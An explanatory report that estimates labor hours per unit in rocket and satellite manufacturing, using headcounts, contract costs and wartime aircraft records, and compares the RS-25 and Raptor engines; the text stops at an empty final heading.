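# Labor content of rocket and satellite manufacturing and the headroom for automation

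## What is labor content, and how can it be estimated?

Labor content is the number of hours of human work that go into one unit of a product, such as a rocket engine, a rocket or a satellite, within a stated boundary. The boundary might include only the people who cut, weld and assemble the hardware, or also the engineers and planners at the same site, or even the workers at the foundry that cast the metal. Widening it can make the figure several times larger. Aerospace companies rarely publish hour counts, so most figures for modern rockets and satellites are rough estimates calculated from headcounts and output, which are easier to find.

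Automation headroom is the factor by which a factory's output could rise if machines and AI supplied all the labor, before another limit, such as materials or test stands, took over. Labor content helps determine this factor but isn't enough on its own, because a product can take many hours of labor even when something else limits output.

### From parts to test

*Analyzing Direct Labor Costs*, a Defense Acquisition University guide for Pentagon contract negotiators, divides manufacturing labor into fabrication (shaping parts from raw or purchased materials), assembly, and quality control (inspection and testing). Rocket and satellite factories need all three kinds of labor.

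To build a liquid-fuel engine, machinists and 3D printer operators make the combustion chamber, the nozzle, the injector that sprays propellant into the chamber, and the turbopumps that force it there at high pressure. Technicians join these with valves, pipes, sensors and wiring. Inspectors check for cracks and bad welds throughout, and a test crew then fires the finished engine on a stand. A rocket stage is mostly tank. Workers form sheet metal into cylinders and domes, weld them together, and pressure-test the tank, then install engines, plumbing and electronics and run final checks. A satellite involves less heavy metalwork and more electronics. Technicians mount circuit boards, batteries, antennas, thrusters and solar panels on a light frame. They then shake the satellite to simulate launch, and heat and cool it in a vacuum chamber to simulate space.

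### Whose hours count

Touch labor means the hours workers spend directly on the hardware, including machining, welding, assembly, inspection and testing. Support labor means the hours of engineers, planners, quality staff, buyers and managers, who don't handle the product. Upstream labor means the hours worked at suppliers of parts, materials and equipment.

Company records don't fit these categories neatly. *Estimating Support Labor for a Production Program* (Platten, 2008) counts everyone who ensures quality as support labor, along with the people who move parts, maintain equipment, order materials and fix problems. According to the Defense Acquisition University, contractors may charge inspection and supervision to a particular job or general overhead, and they usually charge engineering time to the job. So a "direct labor" figure from a contractor's books may leave out inspectors and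 include designers. Estimators often avoid this problem by keeping the categories separate. For example, *Aircraft Airframe Cost Estimating Relationships* (Hess and Romanoff, 1987) uses separate equations for engineering, tooling, manufacturing and quality-control hours.

It is tempting to count touch labor and add a fixed percentage for support. Platten, an estimator at the contractor Northrop Grumman, shows why that fails. In the first year of a sample aerospace program, support staff worked 460,000 hours while the plant built 6 units, or about 77,000 hours per unit. In the tenth year they worked 324,000 hours for 140 units, about 2,300 each. By year 18 output had dropped to 56 units and the figure was back up to about 4,300. Platten fitted the whole history with one equation:

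support hours per year = 284,201 − 814 × √(year × cumulative units) + 23,754 × (units that year)^(1/√year)

The middle term represents experience, which slowly reduces the support a program needs. The last term represents the effect of the production rate, which weakens as the program matures. In year one, each extra unit adds almost 24,000 support hours. By year nine, the exponent on the production rate is one-third, so an eightfold rise in output only doubles the term. Support labor per unit is therefore low on a mature, busy line but can be very high on a new or slow one.

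A manufacturer's count of touch labor hours might refer to standard hours or actual hours. Factories often use standard hours, the time a task should take a qualified worker, including an allowance for breaks, fatigue and delay. The Defense Acquisition University gives the example of a task with 170 minutes of working time, which becomes 200 minutes after a typical 15 percent allowance. Actual hours can be far higher than the standard. In another of the university's examples, a task with a standard of 1.5 hours takes 3 hours.

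### The headcount method

Where nobody publishes hours, the basic estimate is simple:

hours per unit = workers × hours per worker ÷ units made

The figures for headcount, hours and output must all cover the same period. Suppose a hypothetical plant has 500 people who each work 40 hours a week, and it makes 10 units a week. Together they work 20,000 hours a week, so each unit takes 2,000 hours of labor.

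Suppose that 100 of the 500 are designing next year's model. Excluding them gives an estimate of 1,600 hours. Suppose instead that the plant also makes 30 smaller units a week, each needing a quarter of the work of a large one. Those 30 units equal 7.5 large ones, so the estimate for a large unit drops to about 1,140 hours. This second correction depends on knowing how much work a small unit takes relative to a large one, which an outsider usually has to guess.

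The formula is most distorted when a plant is still ramping up. If management has hired 500 people to build ten units a week but only four are coming out, it gives 5,000 hours per unit. Some of the excess is an artifact, because part of the week's work goes into units that won't leave the plant until later. But early units also take longer to build, and the difference can be very large. *Learning by New Experiences* (Mishina) reports that B-17 bomber airframes delivered by Boeing's Seattle plant in September 1941 took 142,837 direct hours each, including subcontractors' work but excluding engines. Those delivered in August 1944 took 15,316. *The Production Record*, a chapter of the official history of the US Army Air Forces, reports that hours per P-47 fighter at one plant fell from 22,200 to 9,100 in a single year. Harris (1963) found that aero-engine makers needed about eighteen months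 to reach their planned peak rate, and that hours per engine fell in assembly and, to a lesser extent, in machining. Because hours can fall this quickly, an hour count for a young product is close to useless without a date.

The headcount method can also be tested against the wartime records, which include both headcounts and hours. Boeing had around 17,000 direct workers in Seattle and delivered 362 B-17s in March 1944. Assuming a 48-hour week, that is about 9,800 direct hours per airframe. The recorded counts for that year were much higher, falling from 18,600 hours in January (in *The Production Record*) to 15,316 in August (in Mishina), mostly because they include subcontracted work, which the headcount leaves out. Mishina puts the subcontracted share at no more than 33 percent, while *The Production Record* puts it at over 40 percent in 1943. If those shares also hold for hours, subtracting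 a third to two-fifths leaves roughly 9,200 to 12,400 hours, a range that includes the headcount estimate. The method therefore works tolerably well when it is clear which work is being counted, but without that information the error here would have been close to a factor of two.

Researchers on the car industry have gone furthest in correcting for such differences. MacDuffie and Pil (1995), in *The International Assembly Plant study*, describe a measure of hours per vehicle that counts production, support and salaried staff, but only for "standard activities" that nearly every assembly plant performs. It excludes metal stamping, seats and wire harnesses, because some plants make them and others buy them. The researchers also exclude absent workers, remove overtime from plants running above capacity, and adjust for vehicle size and options, which together can cut a luxury plant's figure by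 more than 20 percent. After these adjustments, in data from 1989–1990, Japanese plants in Japan averaged 16.8 hours per car, American-owned plants in North America 24.9 and European-owned plants in Europe 35.3. MacDuffie and Pil reject comparisons of plants based on unadjusted employee and output figures. Outsiders studying rocket and satellite manufacturing often have only such figures, so a 50 percent gap between two firms may come entirely from differences in accounting.

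### Why firms that make their own parts look labor-intensive

Vertical integration means making parts in-house that other firms would buy. Suppose the invented plant makes its engine from scratch, using 500 people and 2,000 hours per engine. A rival builds an identical engine at the same rate but buys the castings, valves and pumps, which take suppliers 1,200 hours to make. The rival needs only 200 people, so the formula gives 800 hours per engine. Both engines take 2,000 hours of work in total, but the rival appears two and a half times as productive because the formula leaves out its suppliers' hours.

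Rocket makers differ greatly in how much they outsource. The investment-research firm Sacra reports that SpaceX does 70 percent of Falcon 9 production in-house, while the launch venture of Boeing and Lockheed Martin uses more than 1,200 subcontractors. The 70 percent is a round number from a secondary source and could refer to cost, parts or hours, but the contrast is too large for headcounts to be compared directly. Davis's *Touch Labor Estimate Modeling* describes contractors' models for the F-35 fighter that explicitly adjust for outsourcing.

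We can roughly estimate the missing hours by dividing spending on parts by the suppliers' revenue per employee. If the rival spends $150,000 on parts for each engine, and its suppliers take in $250,000 a year per employee, the parts represent 0.6 of a worker-year, or 1,200 hours at 2,000 hours a year. This covers only the first tier of suppliers, so the count for both firms still omits the people who smelt the metal and build the machine tools.

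### Throughput, cycle time and Little's law

Labor content is a quantity of work, and it doesn't fix how long a unit takes to build. Two other measures deal with time. Throughput is the number of finished units per day, week or year. Cycle time is the time one unit spends in production from start to finish, waiting included. Little's law, which the operations researcher John Little proved in 1961, ties them together:

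units in progress = throughput × cycle time

If the hypothetical plant finishes 10 units a week and each unit spends six weeks there, the plant holds 60 units on average. Its 500 workers then average just over eight per unit, and at 40 hours a week for six weeks, that gives the same 2,000 hours per unit. Fifty people could do that work in one week if they could all reach the hardware at once and no step had to wait for another.

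Little's law needs almost no assumptions about how the factory runs. *Little's Law as Viewed on Its 50th Anniversary* (Little, 2011) gives the physical reason, which is that a waiting item adds to the count of items and accumulates waiting time at the same moment.

Once a factory's floor space is full, the number of units in progress can't grow, so throughput can rise only if cycle time falls. Mishina found this at Boeing, where the average time a bomber spent in the plant fell from 1.48 months in late 1942 to 0.88 in 1943 and 0.48 in 1944. Little of that drop seems to have come from workers getting faster at manual work, since experienced men were leaving and recruits new to factory work were replacing them. Mishina credits better coordination, which reduced waiting, handling and rework. That coordination required more support labor. The production planning and control staff grew from 200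 in 1939 to 2,960 in early 1945 (a figure that includes people working on another bomber, the B-29), while direct hours per airframe fell sharply.

### Hours, cost share and bottlenecks

People often confuse three separate questions: how many hours of labor a unit takes, what share of its cost is labor, and whether labor limits output.

Labor's share of cost depends on wages and on what everything else costs. At $75 an hour, 2,000 hours of labor cost $150,000, which is 15 percent of the cost of a $1 million engine and 75 percent of the cost of a $200,000 one. The share, like the hours, also depends on the boundary. Mishina cites an estimate that wages made up 60 percent of the cost of a bomber's airframe, but notes that materials dominated the cost of the complete airplane.

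Output is labor-limited if it would rise with more workers and nothing else changed. This depends on the bottleneck, the step or input that limits the throughput of the whole line. Suppose each $1 million engine needs 40 hours of weld inspection, and the plant has ten certified inspectors who each work 40 hours a week. The plant can't ship more than ten engines a week. Inspection costs $3,000 per engine, or 0.3 percent of the $1 million, but if two inspectors quit, output falls to eight. Little describes the same thing in hospital emergency departments, where patients wait for too few nurses while extra doctors stand idle. In wartime aircraft production, the scarce people were often managers and engineers. *The Production Record* cites a study that found the time needed to build up management was one of the main limits on the speed of expansion.

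Labor can also dominate cost without limiting output. In a workshop that builds satellites by hand, wages might make up 70 percent of cost, but if each satellite must spend two weeks in the only vacuum chamber, the workshop can deliver at most 26 a year. Neither more technicians nor robots at the workbenches would raise that limit.

Real factories are harder to classify. Boeing's Seattle plant was chronically short of workers and even opened feeder plants in other towns to find them, so more workers would presumably have helped in any given month. But its direct workforce stayed near 17,000 from 1942 on, while monthly deliveries rose from 100 in July 1942 to 362 in March 1944.

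## How many people build rockets and satellites?

Headcounts in today's space industry are much less specific than Boeing's wartime records, which covered the direct workers at one plant that made one product. A company total combines factory staff with designers, launch crews and salespeople, and the official US industry statistics combine rockets with missiles.

The best recent company headcount comes from SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed with US regulators before selling shares to the public. *Inside the real estate supporting SpaceX's growth ambitions* (Boswell, Carlisle and colleagues, 2026) gives staff numbers for two SpaceX sites. *Space Exploration Technologies Corp. (SPCX)* (2026), a page on the investor data site Stock Analysis, gives an earlier SpaceX total and a total for Boeing.

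*Industry Trends*, an archived US government table, counts workers across the whole industry from 1992 to 1999 and separates production workers from everyone else. Mewayz's *NAICS 336414*, a page on a data aggregator's site, gives a total that seems much newer, but without a year or a source. The Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Exploring the 2023 Space Economy* (2025) has the widest count.

| Workforce | Workers | Date | What the count includes | Source |
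|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceX | over 22,000 | March 31, 2026 | Full-time employees worldwide, almost certainly including AI and social media staff | SpaceX |
| SpaceX | 21,000 | December 31, 2025 | Employees; unclear whether AI and social media staff are included | Stock Analysis |
| SpaceX, Hawthorne | more than 6,000 | 2026 article | Rocket, engine, spacecraft and terminal production, plus offices | Boswell and colleagues |
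| SpaceX, Redmond | about 2,000 | 2026 article | Satellite design, production and network operations | Boswell and colleagues |
| Boeing | about 182,000 | 2026 listing | The whole company, mostly aircraft | Stock Analysis |
| US missile and space vehicle plants | 97,700 | 1992 | All employees, of whom 30,100 were production workers | *Industry Trends* |
| US missile and space vehicle plants | 48,700 | 1999 | All employees, of whom 14,900 were production workers | *Industry Trends* |
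| US missile and space vehicle plants | 36,107 | no year given | All employees | Mewayz |
| US private space economy | 373,000 | 2023 | Full- and part-time jobs, including satellite television and GPS equipment | Bureau of Economic Analysis |

These are all reported figures. They don't cover Blue Origin, Rocket Lab, United Launch Alliance (the launch venture of Boeing and Lockheed Martin) or the space divisions of the established prime contractors, so they can't show whether SpaceX employs more people for its output than its rivals do. Boeing's total headcount can't stand in for that of its space division because most of its employees work on aircraft.

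### SpaceX's 22,000 employees

SpaceX's March count of 22,000 employees almost certainly includes staff at xAI and X, although the company doesn't say so outright. SpaceX acquired xAI, an artificial intelligence company that owns the social network X, on February 2, 2026, and its filing uses "SpaceX" to mean the company and all its consolidated subsidiaries. The count excludes part-time workers and any contractors.

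The rise of 1,000 since December doesn't measure how many people came from xAI. SpaceX restated its past accounts as if it had always owned xAI and X, so the December headcount may already include their staff.

SpaceX didn't break the total down by location, as GeekWire points out. The city of Hawthorne, California, lists the company as its largest employer, with more than 6,000 staff, and Boswell and colleagues put the site in Redmond, Washington, at about 2,000. The other 14,000 or so work at the Starship factory at Starbase in South Texas, a plant in Bastrop that makes equipment for the Starlink satellite internet service, an engine test site in McGregor, the launch sites, the data centers and various offices. SpaceX says "several hundred" employees live at Starbase with their families. The number who build Starship must be far larger, but SpaceX hasn't disclosed it.

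Hawthorne's headcount is hard to convert into hours per unit because the site makes so many products. Its staff build both stages of the Falcon 9 and Falcon Heavy rockets, Dragon spacecraft, Merlin engines for the Falcons, Raptor engines for Starship, and the terminals that Starlink customers install at home. To estimate hours per engine, one would have to guess what fraction of the 6,000 staff work on engines, and the result would still leave out the crews who fire those engines on the 15 test stands at McGregor.

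Redmond comes closer to a one-product factory. It built about 70 satellites a week from December 2025 to April 2026, and its staff make the antennas, thrusters, solar arrays and lasers as well as the satellite frames. But people there also design the satellites and operate the network. Some of the machinists who make satellite parts are based in Woodinville, about 13 miles away, and the figure of 2,000 seems to exclude them.

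Floor space gives another reason to be cautious about these headcounts. The Hawthorne buildings that Boswell and colleagues describe cover roughly 580,000 square feet, which is under 100 square feet per employee, including the space that rockets occupy. At Redmond, 2,000 people in 165,530 square feet would have about 83 each. Shift work could explain much of this, since not everyone is in the building at once. The headcounts may also include people in other buildings.

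Planned hiring at the sites is small compared with the company total. According to Boswell and colleagues, a state-backed expansion at Bastrop should create more than 400 jobs, and an expansion in Florida should create 600 by 2030.

### What the official statistics count

US statisticians classify workplaces by industry code. Code 336414 covers complete missiles and space vehicles, 336415 covers their engines, and 336419 covers their other parts. The official definition, *336414 Guided Missile and Space Vehicle Manufacturing*, groups missiles with space vehicles, so the totals can't be used to separate plants that make anti-tank missiles from plants that make orbital rockets.

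The same code leaves out a lot of space work. Ask Kodiak's *national industry 336414* lists satellite factories under code 334220, with makers of broadcasting and wireless equipment. Research and development sites have a separate code unless they build prototypes. A headcount for 336414 therefore includes many missile workers, no satellite factory workers, and only the engineers who work at the plants.

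Vertical integration blurs the categories further, because each workplace gets one code based on its main activity. If SpaceX's Hawthorne site is classified as a space vehicle plant, its engine builders fall under 336414, while people who do the same job at a specialist engine company fall under 336415. Codes for whole companies can be even less informative. SpaceX lists its industry code on the cover of its share-offering document as 7370, which covers computer programming and data processing.

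The Mewayz page lists 36,107 employees at 49 workplaces belonging to 32 firms. Its payroll figure works out to about $145,000 per employee, which suggests the data are from a recent year. SpaceX has 22,000 people, but its share of the industry is smaller than the 60 percent this would imply, because its satellite builders, AI researchers and data center staff all fall outside the industry code.

The Bureau of Economic Analysis counts 373,000 private-sector jobs, ten times as many, because its "space economy" includes anything made for space, anything that needs a signal from space to work, and anything to do with studying space. Satellite television, GPS receivers, insurance and planetariums all count. Manufacturing of every kind accounts for only about a quarter of the space economy's value.

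The Bureau of Economic Analysis (2024) had earlier estimated that there were 347,000 private space jobs in 2022. The difference may not all be growth, because the bureau revised its statistics between the two releases. The series may also have ended. New Space Economy (2026), a blog, reports that the bureau said in March 2026 that it would no longer produce these figures regularly.

The U.S. Census Bureau's *Industry-level Detail Provides New Insights on the Growing Space Economy* (2026) introduced a partial replacement, quarterly workforce data for individual six-digit industry codes, including 336414. In the first results, the share of missile and space vehicle workers aged 55 or over fell from 33 percent in 2014 to 25 percent in 2024. Boeing's wartime recruits showed that a younger workforce isn't necessarily slower.

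### Factory workers and engineers

Most people at these plants didn't work on the factory floor, at least in the 1990s. According to *Industry Trends*, production workers made up 31 percent of missile and space vehicle employment in both 1992 and 1999, and never more than 36 percent in between. Total employment halved over the period, so factory and office jobs each fell by roughly half.

The official category of production workers is somewhat broader than touch labor. It includes people who move materials, maintain machines and supervise a line, as well as those who machine, assemble and inspect. Even so, for every production worker there were about two other employees, including engineers, planners, buyers and managers. An estimate of labor hours per unit based on such a plant's whole headcount would therefore be about three times the hours that production workers spent on each unit. Robots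 that replaced only the production workers would have left about two-thirds of the jobs unchanged.

That split may not fit a company like SpaceX well. It would put about 2,000 of Hawthorne's 6,000 workers in production, but the true number is probably higher. SpaceX makes parts that a traditional contractor would buy, which requires more machinists and welders. It also builds at a high rate, and support labor per unit falls when a plant builds more units, as Platten's figures showed. A range of 2,000 to 4,000 seems reasonable, but it is a guess based on old data from a different kind of plant.

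The 1990s table is more useful for checking a standard assumption of the headcount method, that a worker puts in 2,000 hours a year. Dividing production hours by production workers gives about 1,810 to 2,170 hours, depending on the year, so the assumption is off by less than 10 percent. That error is small compared with the uncertainty about who belongs in the headcount.

A crude measure of labor content for the whole industry is the number of production hours per $1 million of output, in 1997 prices. The plants used about 3,000 hours in 1995 and about 2,070 in 1999, a drop of 31 percent. Some of that drop may be real improvement, but the mix of products could also have changed, or the plants could have started buying more parts from outside, which would have moved the hours to suppliers.

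Data on occupations are newer but cover the much wider space economy. *The Space Economy Workforce and STEM Occupations* (Goldman, Balakrishnan and Highfill, 2025) combines several government datasets and estimates that 56 percent of private space jobs in 2022 were in science, technology, engineering and mathematics, more than double the share in the US workforce.

The 56 percent figure includes skilled manual jobs as well as engineers and scientists. Software developers were the most common occupation overall, followed by assemblers of electrical and electronic equipment and then sales representatives for services. Since the space economy includes television and telecommunications companies, many of those developers probably have nothing to do with building rockets or satellites. The 56 percent figure therefore can't show how a factory's jobs divide between assembly and engineering. The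 1990s production-worker share is old, but it remains the better guide to that split.

### Labor's share of cost

In the 1990s, production workers' wages came to between 5 and 7 percent of the value of shipments from missile and space vehicle plants. Total payroll, which includes everyone else at the plant, is about 27 percent of receipts in the Mewayz data. The two figures come from different periods, but together they suggest that most of the wage bill goes to people who don't work on the factory floor.

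Payroll as a share of sales still leaves out the labor in purchased parts, so labor's share of value added is a better measure here. Value added is the value of an industry's output minus what it buys from others. Figures for the US space economy have to serve as a proxy for rocket and satellite factories. The OECD reports that private US space industries had $192.4 billion of output in 2023, of which $106.9 billion was value added. Their workers earned $57.9 billion in pay and benefits, according to New Space Economy, citing the Bureau of Economic Analysis. That is 30 percent of output but 54 percent of value added.

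The gap between those percentages matters because suppliers have workers too. The price of a finished product is the sum of the value that every firm in the chain adds. If suppliers also pay out about half of their value added to workers, then labor makes up about half of the final price. This rough calculation assumes that rocket and satellite suppliers resemble the space economy in general. Labor could be around 6 percent of the price counting only production workers at the final plant, around 27 percent counting everyone at that plant, and around half counting the whole supply chain.

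Revenue per employee is a poor guide to how much work SpaceX's products take. Stock Analysis puts SpaceX's figure at about $877,000, compared with about $540,000 at the plants in the Mewayz data. But GeekWire reports that 61 percent of SpaceX's 2025 revenue came from the segment that includes Starlink, whose customers mostly pay for an internet connection.

### How much SpaceX makes in-house

SpaceX says it makes about 80 percent of Starship in-house, but doesn't say whether that is a share of the cost, parts, mass or hours. The figure comes from a passage promoting the company's plan to build its own chip factory, so SpaceX had an interest in presenting in-house production as a strength. The claim that SpaceX makes most of Starship itself is still believable, given the range of things its sites make.

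SpaceX's in-house work on Starship is spread across several sites. It makes the engines and various other components in Hawthorne and the heat-shield tiles in Florida, then tests the engines at McGregor before assembling the rocket at Starbase. A headcount for Starbase alone, if SpaceX published one, would omit some of the company's own labor on Starship as well as that of outside suppliers.

How the 80 percent affects comparisons depends on what it measures. If it refers to hours, total hours are the in-house hours divided by 0.8, or a quarter more. For a hypothetical rival that does only 40 percent of the work itself, total hours would be 2.5 times the in-house hours. If both companies reported the same in-house hours per rocket, the rival's rocket would therefore have taken twice as much work.

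If the 80 percent refers to cost, the missing hours depend on how much labor the purchased parts contain. At $540,000 of revenue per employee, the average in the Mewayz data, each $1 million of parts represents about 3,700 hours of work at the supplier. At $250,000, the figure assumed earlier for the hypothetical engine plant, it represents 8,000 hours. Smaller machine shops are probably closer to the lower revenue figure, and so to 8,000 hours. If SpaceX was counting parts, the percentage can't be sensibly converted to hours, because a purchased bolt and a purchased flight computer would each count as one part.

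## How many labor hours go into a rocket engine?

A large liquid-fuel rocket engine seems to take anywhere from a few thousand to several hundred thousand hours of labor, depending on who builds it. Both ends of that range are estimates based on prices and headcounts. The low end is for Raptor, the engine of SpaceX's Starship, and the high end is for the RS-25, which powered the Space Shuttle and now powers NASA's Space Launch System (SLS), the rocket for the Artemis Moon missions. The two engines have about the same thrust.

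### Where the hours go in an RS-25

The RS-25 is well documented, mostly because NASA had to pay to restart production. The agency had 16 engines left over from the Shuttle, and each SLS flight discards four, so in late 2015 it hired Aerojet Rocketdyne, now part of L3Harris, to build more.

The nozzle takes the most labor, according to L3Harris' *Aerojet Rocketdyne Completes RS-25 Certification Testing for Artemis V and Beyond*. Its inner wall is a layer of tubes carrying very cold liquid hydrogen, which keeps the metal from melting in exhaust at about 6,000 degrees Fahrenheit. In 2025, according to Sloss' *L3Harris testing brand new RS-25 engines for future Artemis launches*, workers in Los Angeles fitted reinforcing bands around an outer jacket, a robotic welder joined the metal, and a large oven heat-treated it. A machine shop in Indianapolis then cut the inner surface that would hold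 the tubes, and the shell returned to Los Angeles.

Stacking the tubes took half as many touch labor hours on the fourth new nozzle as on the first. Workers also scrapped 90 percent fewer tubes on the fourth than on the previous three. Cumulative output doubled twice between the first nozzle and the fourth, so the hours fell by about 29 percent per doubling. At that rate, the 24th nozzle would need about a fifth of the first one's stacking hours. The rate probably won't last, because L3Harris credits new tools and techniques, which a factory can introduce only once. The labor saving also applies only to tube stacking.

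Workers now make the main combustion chamber by bonding its pieces together under high heat and pressure. Aerojet Rocketdyne (2023) reported that the new chamber has 71 percent fewer welds and takes 22 months less to make. L3Harris says fabrication time fell by half, so it apparently went from about 44 months to 22. This is a reduction in cycle time rather than labor hours, but each eliminated weld also removes the labor of preparing and inspecting it.

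Removing parts can save surprisingly little time. Aerojet Rocketdyne eliminated 1,200 parts from the powerhead, the structural core that holds the injectors and turbopumps, but the first unit took only 15 percent less time to fabricate. The savings may be larger on later units.

Turbopumps are also slow to make. They handle huge flows at high pressure, and their fast-spinning parts need precise machining, balancing and inspection. Engines need them because propellant must enter the combustion chamber at a higher pressure than the burning gas inside, and tanks strong enough to supply that pressure would be too heavy (Potter 2026, *How SpaceX Streamlined the Raptor Engine*).

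L3Harris technicians at NASA's Stennis Space Center in Mississippi gather the finished components into kits, assemble the engine and move it to a test stand. According to L3Harris, the acceptance firing lasts 500 seconds. The crew then checks the mechanical and electrical systems again and puts the engine into storage.

Pipes, sensors and wiring add work at every stage. *Next-Generation RS-25 Engines for the NASA Space Launch System* (Ballard, 2017) lists the savings NASA and its contractor sought, including removing unnecessary sensors and their wiring harnesses, dropping outdated inspections and replacing flexible metal ducts with hoses. The team also tried to eliminate an expensive fuel flowmeter but kept it because the alternative couldn't measure the flow accurately enough.

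### Estimating the RS-25's hours

NASA's Office of Inspector General (NASA OIG, 2024) reports that a Shuttle-era RS-25 cost $104.5 million to manufacture. NASA and Aerojet Rocketdyne projected that each new engine would cost $70.5 million from the seventh onward. Space Today quotes the inspector general as explaining that such figures include materials, engineering support and touch labor, but not project management or overhead. The auditors found $2.3 billion in other costs and fees.

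The whole contract was worth $3.6 billion by June 2022, or $150 million for each of the 24 engines. This figure is too broad to measure labor content because the contract also covers restarting the production line, certifying the new design and preparing some of the old Shuttle engines. The auditors concluded that NASA couldn't determine the full cost of a single engine.

For the first six engines, the contract lists materials and production separately. Before fees, materials came to $354.6 million and production to $437.7 million. Production was 55 percent of the total, or about $73 million per engine. Some of that presumably paid for outside machining, but most of it should be labor at Aerojet Rocketdyne.

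Turning dollars into hours requires an hourly cost. Average pay at US missile and space vehicle plants, about $145,000 a year in the Mewayz data, works out to $72 an hour. Benefits and factory overhead could plausibly raise that to between $100 and $200. At those rates:

- **Engines 1 to 6:** $73 million ÷ $100–200 = 365,000 to 730,000 hours each.
- **Engines 7 to 24:** 55 percent of $70.5 million is about $39 million, which gives 190,000 to 390,000 hours each.

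The second estimate depends on a projected cost, and on labor keeping the same share of it.

A headcount provides a check. In a May 2020 interview in Sloss's *Aerojet Rocketdyne expands operations to deliver four SLS engines a year*, Jim Maser, who ran the company's space business, said that about 700 people were working on the RS-25. If they all worked full time, they put in about 1.4 million hours a year. The plant was set up to build two engines a year and was expanding to build four, so the estimate is 350,000 to 700,000 hours per engine.

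Those 700 people were also restarting the line, building certification hardware and supporting the first SLS flight, and they hadn't yet delivered a new flight engine. The headcount estimate should therefore be higher than the price-based one for engines 7 to 24. Program work could account for much of the difference. The contract includes $427.2 million for integration, testing and program operations on those 18 engines, or about $24 million each. If all of that paid for labor, it would add 120,000 to 240,000 hours per engine, for a total of 310,000 to 630,000.

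These figures include both touch labor and support labor. If production workers worked about a third of the hours, matching their share of the industry's jobs in the 1990s, a later engine would need roughly 65,000 to 130,000 hours of touch labor.

Materials for each of the first six engines cost about $59 million. At the $250,000 to $540,000 of annual revenue per supplier employee used earlier, that represents another 220,000 to 470,000 hours of upstream labor per engine.

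### Production rates

Maser said in 2020 that an RS-25 took a little over four years to build. By Little's law, a plant that finishes four a year would have at least 16 engines in progress at any time. Norris reports in *Aerojet Rocketdyne Begins New SLS Engine Production* that the company spent $59 million to add 30,000 square feet to its Los Angeles plant. Maser explained that the nozzles are large and need storage space between operations.

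Production had not yet reached the goal of four engines a year in November 2025. Chambers were being made at that rate, but powerheads, nozzles and turbopumps were behind. L3Harris test-fired the first new flight engine in June 2025, about two years later than it had expected in 2020.

SpaceX was building Raptors far faster several years earlier. Elon Musk said the company was finishing almost one every 48 hours, according to Teslarati, and Wccftech's *SpaceX Has Built Nearly 400 Starship Raptor Rocket Engines* dates that rate to 2021. NASA official Mark Kirasich said the rate doubled the following year. Payload reported a similar rate of about one a day, citing a Musk presentation.

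That rate may not have lasted long. SpaceX had built its 100th Raptor by July 2021, according to Tesla Oracle's *SpaceX celebrates the build of its 100th Starship Raptor engine* (2021). If the total had reached nearly 400 shortly before the first full Starship flight in April 2023, SpaceX averaged only about one engine every two days in between.

In 2021, Musk aimed to build two to four Raptors a day at a second factory at the Texas test site. SpaceX's 2026 filing still places Raptor production in Hawthorne and lists scaling it up as one of the steps needed to reach the company's planned launch rate. Each Starship needs 39 engines, so one engine a day would equip about nine new vehicles a year.

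Launch counts give a minimum production rate for Merlin, the engine of the Falcon rockets. SpaceX made 165 Falcon 9 flights in 2025 and discarded one upper-stage Merlin on each, so it built at least 165 that year unless it was using up old stock. Each new booster needs nine more, but most flights reuse a booster.

| Engine | Date | Rate | Status | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RS-25 | May 2020 | 2 a year | Planned capacity, before any deliveries | Sloss |
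| RS-25 | November 2025 | 4 a year | Achieved for chambers, a goal for whole engines | Sloss |
| Raptor | 2021 | About 1 every two days | Achieved | Teslarati, Wccftech |
| Raptor | 2022 | About 1 a day | Achieved, perhaps briefly | Wccftech |
| Raptor | July 2021 | 2 to 4 a day | Goal | Tesla Oracle |
| Merlin | 2025 | At least 165 a year | Calculated from launches | SpaceX |

### Estimating hours for Raptor, Merlin and BE-4

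Prices for private engines are much less reliable than NASA's. Business 2 Community, a business news site, gives about $2 million to $2.5 million for a SpaceX engine comparable to the RS-25, which must be Raptor, and $8 million to $20 million for Blue Origin's BE-4. These figures may leave out development, and companies can understate what their own engines cost.

Labor's share of those prices is also unknown. It could be low if expensive alloys and machines make up most of the cost, or high if the company makes most parts itself. If labor accounts for 30 to 70 percent of the price and costs the same $100 to $200 an hour as before, a Raptor takes 3,000 to 17,500 labor hours and a BE-4 takes 12,000 to 140,000.

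Hawthorne's headcount sets a rough ceiling on the SpaceX figure. The site's roughly 6,000 staff work around 12 million hours a year. If they made 165 Merlins and 365 Raptors in a year, the average engine took at most about 23,000 hours at Hawthorne, even if nobody there did anything else. At half that Raptor rate, the ceiling would be about 35,000 hours. The real number must be far lower, because Hawthorne makes much else besides engines. If 1,000 to 2,000 of the staff work on engines, which is a guess, the average is 4,000 to 12,000 hours across the two Raptor rates.

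This check combines a 2026 headcount with 2025 launches and Raptor rates from 2021 and 2022, and it leaves out the test crews at McGregor. Still, only a very large error would bring SpaceX's hours near the RS-25's.

| Engine | Hours per engine (all calculated) | Hours per kilonewton of thrust | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| RS-25, new engines 1–6 | 365,000–730,000 | 160–320 | Contracted production cost |
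| RS-25, new engines 7–24 | 190,000–390,000 | 85–170 | Projected manufacturing cost |
| RS-25, all program staff | 350,000–700,000 | 150–310 | 700 people, two to four engines a year |
| BE-4 | 12,000–140,000 | 5–60 | Quoted price |
| Raptor | 3,000–17,500 | 1–8 | Quoted price |
| Merlin and Raptor, average | 4,000–12,000 | not calculated | Guessed share of Hawthorne staff |

All the rows include support labor and exclude suppliers' labor. The thrust column uses Ballard's figure of 2,279 kilonewtons for the RS-25 in a vacuum. Interesting Engineering's *spaceX is building one next gen Raptor engine every day* describes the second version of Raptor as practically equal to the RS-25, and Business 2 Community calls the BE-4 similar in power. An engine's worth also depends on how much push it gets from each kilogram of propellant, and the RS-25, which burns hydrogen, gets more than the methane-burning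 Raptor.

The ratio of the two engines' labor hours is less uncertain than the hours themselves. If both companies pay about the same for an hour of labor, the hourly rate cancels out, and an RS-25 from the later batch takes 22 to 65 times as many hours as a Raptor, with a middle estimate of 35.

Output per worker gives a more conservative comparison. Four RS-25s a year from 700 people is 0.006 engines per worker. Hawthorne's 530 engines from 6,000 people would be 0.09, about 15 times as many. Adjusting for Merlin's lower thrust, a little under 200,000 pounds, reduces the ratio to about 12. The true gap is probably wider, because this comparison assumes a production rate the RS-25 hadn't reached and counts everyone at Hawthorne as engine labor.

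### Why the RS-25 takes so much more work

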